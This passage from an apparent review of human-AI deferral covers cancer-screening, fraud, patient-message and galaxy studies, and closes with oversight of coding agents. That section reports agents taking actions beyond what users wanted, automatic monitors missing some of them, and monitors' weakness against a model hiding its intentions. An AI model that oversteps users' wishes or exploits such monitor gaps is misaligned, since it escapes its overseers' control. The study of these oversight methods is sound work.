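| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| The same, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that, compared with double reading, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. The 66% matches the fall from 2.1 readings to 0.7. The 25% looks somewhat high, since the specificities in the table imply about 200 fewer false positives out of roughly 990, or about 20%. Only about a third of the mammograms would go to readers, and the AI would decide the rest alone. Unlike the AI in MASAI or Córdoba, it could recall a woman without any radiologist agreeing.

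Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. This claim is much less convincing. Specificity was 0.4 points higher, but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, and the lower sensitivity counts as no worse only because the researchers allowed a loss of five points. On these numbers, a programme would miss about 13 more cancers for every 100 false alarms it avoided.

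CoDoC also helped with AI weaknesses it had no direct information about. The AI raised too many false alarms among women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of their cases although it wasn't given their ages. This recovered much of the loss, but CoDoC still did no better than the human reader in that group.

The tuberculosis results show when deferral is pointless. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had judged chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. All five systems outperformed the radiologists, yet CoDoC still improved three of them, because people who are worse overall can still be better on some cases. It raised those systems' specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points by sending roughly one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist. CoDoC did not improve the two best systems. The researchers then gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test data itself, with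 up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even this barely helped, so no rule based on those systems' scores could have made good use of the radiologists. An organisation can run the same check before it hires reviewers.

All of this evidence is retrospective. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical and not conducted in clinical settings, and the full paper calls for prospective studies. The clinicians' opinions came from records made when they read every mammogram, and the simulation assumes that they would have made the same decisions if they had read only the cases the AI selected. The experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt this assumption. The Córdoba trial comes closer to a prospective test, but it used a fixed cut-off on the AI's score and did not estimate where radiologists would do better than the AI.

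### Unequal harms and reviewers with full schedules

CoDoC treats clinicians as interchangeable and puts no firm limit on how many cases they receive. Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a method called DeCCaF for a team whose members have different skills and limited time. One model estimates the chance that an application for a bank account is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge that application correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost without exceeding anyone's quota.

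Assigning the batch as a whole matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana would be right on the first case 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 50%. If a manager gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and together they average 1.45 correct decisions out of two. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises the average to 1.8.

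Unequal harms also change which cases count as uncertain. In the central version of the experiment, accepting a fraudulent application costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. If a missed fraud costs 1, a wrongful rejection costs 0.057. Whether an application is fraudulent is most uncertain at a 50% chance of fraud, but rejecting it is still clearly right and has an expected cost of only 0.029. At a 5.4% chance of fraud, accepting and rejecting both have an expected cost of about 0.054. A good reviewer could reduce the expected cost more by looking at the second application, because the AI's decision there has nearly twice the expected cost.

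Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier. The table covers the smaller of two sets of alerts and gives the cost per 100 alerts, counting one missed fraud as 1. The last column is calculated from the study's error rates.

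| Cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrongful rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | DeCCaF | Missed frauds per analyst in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 times | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 17.5 times | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 55 |
| 3.5 times | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 162 |

Across the six versions of the experiment, DeCCaF lowered costs by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with an earlier learning-to-defer method. In the middle row, about half of the improvement over the classifier came from having analysts at all, and the rest came from choosing who got which case.

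This experiment is only indirect evidence about scarce review. The classifier and each simulated analyst had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts decided 90% of them. The experiment therefore mostly tested which analyst should review a case, and hardly tested which cases should go without review. That was determined earlier, by which cases the first model flagged. At the threshold for the smaller set, it flagged only 52.1% of the frauds, and no division of the alerts could catch the rest. The experiment also cannot show how real analysts would behave, because the simulated ones were formulas whose errors depended on the details of each application.

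In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) point out that ranking cases requires having all of them before making the first decision. Most organisations receive cases one at a time, so they need a cut-off set in advance. Their method builds each person's share of the work into the training. In one test on medical images, three experts had accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%, and the AI decided about a quarter of the cases. Without limits on each share, the method gave 46% of all the cases to the best expert and was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% with equal shares. Nguyen and colleagues consider this small loss of accuracy acceptable to avoid overworking one person. But the number of errors rose by about 40%, which could matter a great deal if the errors are missed cancers.

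A fixed cut-off also ignores how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty for deferral with the queue. A case worth deferring when few others are waiting may not be worth deferring when 50 are, because it delays all those behind it. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes in the data, such as new kinds of fraud. Its system estimates how unfamiliar the current cases are and switches between deferral policies accordingly. In fraud detection, it outperformed earlier methods.

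### Giving a whole case to the human or to the AI

Deferral rules usually assume that either the AI or a person decides, but in many hospitals a radiologist decides after seeing the AI's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

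The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when they were close to zero and reduced it when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that radiologists made with the AI's evidence. They gave it too little weight, about 0.26 in the best-fitting model, where correct reasoning would give it 1. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If both assessments reflect the same faint shadow, the AI's result adds little, but the radiologists counted it as further evidence. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates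 on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The researchers then used the results to calculate the best way to divide the cases, which amounts to the deferral rule with dollar costs added. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and an AI reading at zero, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more cases, but never more than about 51%. The AI should decide the rest even if radiologists' time were free, because it was more accurate on those cases, as in case D of the invented example. Radiologists should decide most of the cases assigned to them without seeing the AI's estimate.

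That last finding is hard to reconcile with the result from Córdoba, where radiologists with AI support found 22% more cancers in the examinations they read. However, the two studies involved different tasks and different kinds of AI support. The mammography software was newer and could point to a suspicious spot, while the X-ray system, from 2019, gave only probabilities. The X-ray experiment is a good reason to test whether reviewers do better without the AI's output, but it doesn't show that they always will.

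Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to divide cases but did not test the division. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this kind of division on a different task, in which online participants judged whether statements were true with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence and used this to predict the results of five policies. In a second experiment, the results of all five were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. In the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining cases made no detectable difference.

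The researchers used the same measurements to estimate the effect of a better AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy sent far fewer statements to people and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Professional fact-checkers might have remained useful for longer than the participants, who were not experts. But a deferral rule fitted to an older AI may send people cases on which they no longer help.

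### Too few errors to learn from

Building a deferral rule requires data on how well people do on the cases the AI gets wrong, and a good AI produces few such cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred cases for training. At a prevalence of 0.6%, however, 300 ordinary screening mammograms would contain about two cancers, so a programme would have to add more cancers to the training set. This works with CoDoC if the added cancers are typical, because it analyses women with and without cancer separately.

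For the British test, the researchers fitted the rule on 12,169 mammograms with 243 cancers and used another 48,586 to choose its settings. Even this may include too few of the cancers that matter most, those to which the AI gives low scores. In Córdoba, 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found had such scores. The same share of the 243 British cancers would be about 13. If clinicians had flagged 8 of those 13, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity on such cancers would be about 32% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether reading low-scoring mammograms is worthwhile. Narrowing it to about ten points either way would take around 100 such cancers. If the AI missed a cancer in 0.2% of low-scoring cases, finding 100 would require 50,000 of those cases, each with a known outcome and a human opinion.

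Small samples also make good results less certain. On one American dataset, CoDoC matched radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% with 53% fewer readings. But the researchers had only 26 cancers for tuning, and the test set seems to have contained about 30, of which CoDoC and the radiologists each found about 29. With so few cancers, CoDoC's true sensitivity could be as low as 83%.

DeCCaF had the same difficulty. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, the simulated analysts rejected applications freely and missed only about nine frauds each in the training data. The model that predicted whether an analyst would be right then ranked cases worse than chance, and on the smaller set of alerts DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. On the larger set it still beat random assignment by about 15%, probably because it could identify which alerts to leave to the classifier.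 A shortage of examples therefore doesn't always make the method useless, but the shortage is likely to be worst where a miss is very harmful, because reviewers are most careful there.

Most early methods for deferring to several experts needed every expert's opinion on every training case, but researchers have found ways to use less data. DeCCaF needs only one opinion per case, and Nguyen and colleagues' method estimates the missing opinions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which expert opinions to collect during training. Under favourable conditions, the number it needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases require about ten times as many opinions. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a deferral rule that flags cases where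 it is unclear whether to defer, so that an organisation can treat them more cautiously. These methods make better use of the errors in the data, but they cannot learn from errors that nobody has recorded.

The older reject rule, which defers whatever the AI is unsure about, has the advantage of needing no data on the reviewers. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large set of eye data, including cases unlike those in the training data, and found measures of uncertainty promising. An organisation with only a few recorded errors may do better to start with the reject rule and check by experiment whether its reviewers help on the cases they receive.

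Once a deferral rule is in use, reviewers no longer give opinions on the cases the AI keeps, so, as with rule-out, the system gets no new data on how reviewers would judge those cases. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, mainly for fairness, since an analyst who receives the hardest cases will look worse than her colleagues. The random cases can also be used to retrain the system, though, as with any random audit, they turn up rare errors slowly.

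## What people do with the cases an AI hands them

Deferral rules such as CoDoC assume that people will judge the deferred cases as accurately as they did when they read every case. This holds only if a reviewer's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases they review, or on being told that the AI has declined to answer. Recent experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

### When the AI declines to answer

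Selective prediction means hiding an AI's output where it is likely to mislead and leaving the person to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it on 259 American hospital clinicians, nearly three quarters of them physicians, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026). The cases came from 45 real patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these three conditions, and each has its own standard treatment, so for each patient the clinicians decided separately whether to treat each condition.

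Each clinician judged nine patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. In place of misleading scores, the other 134 saw a message that the model deferred to them. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition.

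The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which of the 135 scores to withhold. They withheld 28, about 90% of which were wrong. No real system could identify its own errors that well, so the test favoured selective prediction. The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
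| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

They suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had scores, because those came to mind more easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia might treat only the heart failure.

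The second explanation applies only when an AI gives several answers about one case. In an earlier conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. The problem may therefore be smaller for mammography software that gives one score per examination than for chest X-ray software that checks for dozens of findings.

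The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the experiment. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, so clinicians may have become less thorough as the survey went on. A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened. One result suggests misunderstanding instead. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, missed treatments were only 2 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points among the other 181. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

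Clinicians were wrong on 38% of these decisions when they worked without AI and on 45% after the AI deferred to them, although that difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it changes which cases are worth deferring. Suppose the AI has a 42% chance of error on a decision. A rule fitted to clinicians working alone would defer that decision because their error rate is 4 points lower, but deferring it would raise the chance of error by 3 points.

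### When most of the pile is alike

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined the other condition, that reviewers' accuracy on a case does not depend on the rest of the pile. A model that has seen few examples of a class tends to be less sure about it, so it defers a larger share of those cases. The researchers first trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If 3.2% of the test images also showed a collapsed lung, such images made up 12% to 16% of the deferred pile.

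Deferred cases can also be much more heavily skewed toward one class. The researchers repeated the exercise with a model that classified telescope images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. When they removed most examples of one class from the training data, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third.

The researchers then gave such piles to online participants, 226 of whom were included in the analysis. Each classified 150 galaxy images after being told that an AI had deferred them. Participants were randomly assigned a pile in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth, and the images for every pile came from the same two pools. They received no feedback on their answers. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall accuracy.

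| Pile | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Participants did worse on whichever class made up most of their pile, because they answered as if the classes were much closer to evenly split. The mostly smooth pile contained only 15 non-smooth galaxies, but participants labelled about 64 images non-smooth, about 13 of them correctly. Their ability to tell the classes apart hardly changed, since the average of the two class accuracies was between 72% and 75% in every pile.

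Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt themselves and pick something else. In the unbalanced piles, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run.

That pattern is weak evidence for the explanation, because it would appear even if participants judged every image separately. In the mostly smooth pile, a long run is usually a run of "smooth" answers, so it ends with a "non-smooth" answer, and four in five "non-smooth" answers in that pile were wrong. With the error rates in the table, someone who ignored their earlier answers would be right about 64% of the time when they switched after a single answer, and 43% of the time when they switched after five identical ones. It is still plausible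 that participants expected an even split, since they had seen six examples of each class before they started and nobody told them the true proportions.

### Reconciling this with the prevalence effect

In the galaxy study, participants were most accurate on the rare class and over-reported it. This looks like the reverse of the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare.

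In both findings, the mix of cases changes how much evidence people demand but has little effect on how well they tell the classes apart. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

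The findings conflict on the direction of the shift, and feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. In the pooled studies, the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who is repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, people may doubt whether they would recognise a target. When classifying items one at a time, they may then widen their idea of the rare category, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. The galaxy task was of this kind, so concept change explains its result at least as well as the test-taker's effect.

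The reversal is less dependable than the ordinary effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected over 300,000 judgements from 803 people on whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. With feedback, people were more reluctant to answer "melanoma" when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, they were slightly less reluctant at 20%, but that difference could be due to chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested the same question with cancerous blood cells. As Caruso and colleagues summarise it, rarity made both experts and novices more reluctant with feedback and had no significant effect without it.

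Experienced specialists looking for disease will probably show the ordinary prevalence effect, flagging more cases when disease is more common. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study, for example, recalled more women when half of the cases they read were cancers. New reviewers who sort unfamiliar AI outputs without feedback may instead behave like the participants in the galaxy study and reject many correct outputs.

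### Methods that allow for a changing reviewer

Some newer deferral methods allow a reviewer's accuracy to change during a session. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, introduced one called FALCON in April. It counts the cases the reviewer has already handled. The reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

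*accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (cases handled − midpoint)))*

Here *k* sets how steeply accuracy declines, and the midpoint is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between peak and floor. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 45%, a midpoint of 75 cases and *k* at 0.08, all within the ranges the researchers used, accuracy is 89% after 50 cases, 70% after 75 and 51% after 100.

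Under this model, each deferral eventually makes later ones less useful, so the system has to plan ahead. It may decide a moderately hard case itself to save the reviewer for harder ones. FALCON learns when to do this by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty for deferring more or fewer cases than the budget allows.

On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over all ways of dividing the work. When every method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue, FALCON's advantage was 5 points for a reviewer who tired quickly and under 1 point for one who barely tired.

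Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON only with simulated reviewers, even in what they call a real-world check. For that check, they simulated a reviewer of colon tissue slides using a fatigue curve from a 1997 mammography study, in which readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

Evidence from real screening does not fit such a curve. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 readers on the mammograms of over a million Englishwomen. Cancer detection did not fall as readers went through 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They chose their own breaks, so they may have stopped before they got tired. A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips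 and colleagues cite did find that the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. A programme that used FALCON with the 1997 curve could take cases away from readers who were still detecting cancers as well as before.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) proposed a method that learns how accuracy typically changes over a session and uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it does not need a fixed curve. In one test, simulated reviewers copied the accuracy patterns of three online workers who had each labelled 200 everyday images. The method was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than ordinary deferral. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

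The replay is better evidence than a simulated reviewer, but it cannot show how people react to deferral, because the workers labelled every image they were given and no AI chose the images or told them it had abstained. The workers were also unusual. The researchers picked them from 18 workers, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. In a separate test on chest X-rays, the researchers simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated the changes in accuracy.

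Most of the benefit came from learning how a reviewer's accuracy typically changes over a session. In the image test, the method lost at most 0.4 points when it had no information about whether the reviewer's answers were right. This is encouraging for uses such as cancer screening, where it can take years to learn of a miss. The reviewer's record mattered more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets that record only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her to check.

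### What a designer can do now

The most useful step is to measure how accurately reviewers judge the deferred cases, under the conditions they will work in, and to base the deferral rule on the results. An organisation could also hide the deferral notice from a random half of reviewers to test whether it affects their decisions.

Mixing ordinary cases into the deferred pile makes it harder for reviewers to tell which cases the AI was unsure about. The extra cases can also serve as an audit if the designer picks them at random from those the AI would have kept. But none of these experiments tested mixing, and it could backfire when the target is rare. Suppose 15% of the deferred X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the designer adds an equal number that the AI would have kept, of which about 2% show one. The share falls to about 8.5%, which could make reviewers miss more collapsed lungs.

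To make a lopsided set of deferred cases more even, the designer has to add cases from the less common class. If 90 of 100 deferred cases belong to one class, bringing its share down to 70% takes about 29 extra cases, and an even split takes 80. Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect takes less work. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but did not test the warning.

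When an AI gives several scores for one patient, the designer could withhold all of them whenever one is unreliable, so that the remaining scores do not draw attention away from the missing one. However, the 23 patients with misleading scores in the respiratory experiment had 69 scores in total, and hiding all of them would have removed 41 that were mostly right.

Another option is to ask for the person's judgement first. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment. People made an initial estimate, then saw the algorithm's score only if it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. They made better predictions than people who always saw the score. A missing score could not have influenced the initial estimate, which people had already made.

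Practice with feedback can also change how readily reviewers report a problem. In Wolfe's experiment, people who had just judged a set that was half melanomas, with feedback, were more willing to report melanoma in the next set, and they generally raised more false alarms too. The effect was as strong in the second half of the later set as in the first, and it did not depend significantly on how long people waited between sets. Such practice would suit reviewers who miss rare errors, but it would lead reviewers who already reject too many correct outputs to reject even more.

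## Approving every output: AI-drafted patient messages and coding-agent requests

An organisation can avoid choosing which outputs to check by having a person approve all of them. Like double reading, this policy needs no threshold and leaves no outputs unreviewed. Hospitals use it for AI-drafted replies to patients. Some AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, also ask permission before each action. The protection this policy gives depends on how many errors people catch when nearly everything they review is fine.

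### Doctors checking drafted replies

Some hospitals use a language model to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 American primary-care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

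When 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, at least 13 missed each of the four errors and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

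Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% let each error through, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how well its doctors were checking.

Nobody in the simulation answered the same messages without a draft, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to automation bias. A doctor writing alone might have overlooked the blood clot too. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual. But 22% of the drafts had errors, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors could miss an even larger share of them because of the prevalence effect.

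### Time saved and time lost

In real hospitals, clinicians rewrite or ignore most drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The software did not let them send a draft directly. For each message, they chose to start from the draft or a blank page.

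| | Share of replies | Median time before starting the reply | Median time writing | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 42% | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft, final text matched at least 10% of it | 25% | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft, final text matched less than 10% of it | 33% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

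Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft wrote faster but took longer to start, so their total time was about the same. Their replies were longer, at 54 words against 34, so patients may have got more for the same amount of clinician time. But the clinicians chose when to use a draft, and if they did so mainly for simple questions, the comparison overstates how useful the drafts were.

A New York health system had a similar experience in 2023–24. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. If each used draft typically saves 24 seconds, staff save about 466 seconds per 100 drafts. That saving disappears if they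 spend more than about six seconds on each of the 81 or so they don't use. They may well do so, since the researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message (TechTarget). The AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply.

Who checks the drafts also matters. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians only 3. In another pilot, drafts saved no measurable time, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

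One reason for the small savings is that drafts often differ from what the clinician wants to write. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from language models small enough for a hospital to run itself with replies that paid clinicians had written to 300 real messages. Without special training, the models' drafts contained 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. After training on past conversations, 15% of the drafts' content matched, but the drafts contained only 16% of the clinicians' content. The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. These figures overstate the necessary editing, because a clinician can accept a sentence that she would not have written. The researchers also estimated the editing without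 timing anyone.

Drafts from better models should need fewer edits and save more time. But a clinician can also save time by checking drafts less, so a hospital that measures only time saved could mistake less checking for better drafts.

### People approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents request approval far more often than a patient portal does, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of the plans that the agent presents before a larger piece of work, and Anthropic reports that they rejected 39% of them.

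Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by the 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety checking, because the most common reason for them was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%).

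Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a mode in which a second AI system reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by its agent Codex, 9,280 stayed within a restricted part of the computer and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. In four cases the agent then found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Under the old rule, people would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

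The developers measured the two systems' errors on different sets of cases.

| | Actions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary actions by its own staff's agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| OpenAI, invented actions of the same kind | Not given | Missed about 10% |

With only 52 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also has the verification bias seen in rule-out, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. The automatic check might do worse on overreaching actions that nobody noticed. Both companies warn that their systems do not guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues add that automatic review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

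### A direct comparison

To compare people with the automatic check on the same cases, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
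|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. The table also shows that having people review every command the check let through would raise the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to only 943. The gain would be small because the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the check had missed, compared with 15% of those it had caught. As with pairs of radiologists, the second reviewer tended to miss what the first had missed.

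These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own. Anthropic also makes the product that did well. But the gap is so large that real users could be four times as vigilant as the testers and still catch fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. English screening readers showed no decline over a batch, but they were specialists doing a single task, whereas permission requests interrupt people trying to do something else.

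### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that its users are not paying attention. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The table shows three invented reviewers, each of whom refuses 300 requests.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 | 210 | 97% |
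| Inattentive | 14 | 286 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

All three reviewers have the same approval rate because the rate depends almost entirely on how they treat harmless requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer is a real example of the first kind. It approved about 99% of requests in actual use, yet refused 90% of the overreaching actions in a separate test.

Changes in the approval rate are equally ambiguous. The rise from 93% to 97% in Claude Code could mean that the agent improved, that its users became less careful, or that the mix of users and requests changed. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, but some rejections may be a matter of taste, so the rate does not show that users catch more of the serious mistakes. Wang and Wang note that a low edit rate can likewise reflect good drafts, superficial review or automation bias.

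An approval rate sets an upper limit on how many dangerous requests reviewers can have caught. If reviewers approved 97% of requests and an audit found that 10% were dangerous, they must have missed at least 70% of the dangerous ones, because they refused only 3% of all requests.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires errors that someone else already knows about, such as planted ones. Five planted requests are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches about 90% of dangerous requests from one who catches about 14%. The first would catch at least three of the five 99% of the time, and the second would do so only 2% of the time. Measuring smaller differences, or the share of subtle errors that get through, requires many more planted errors.

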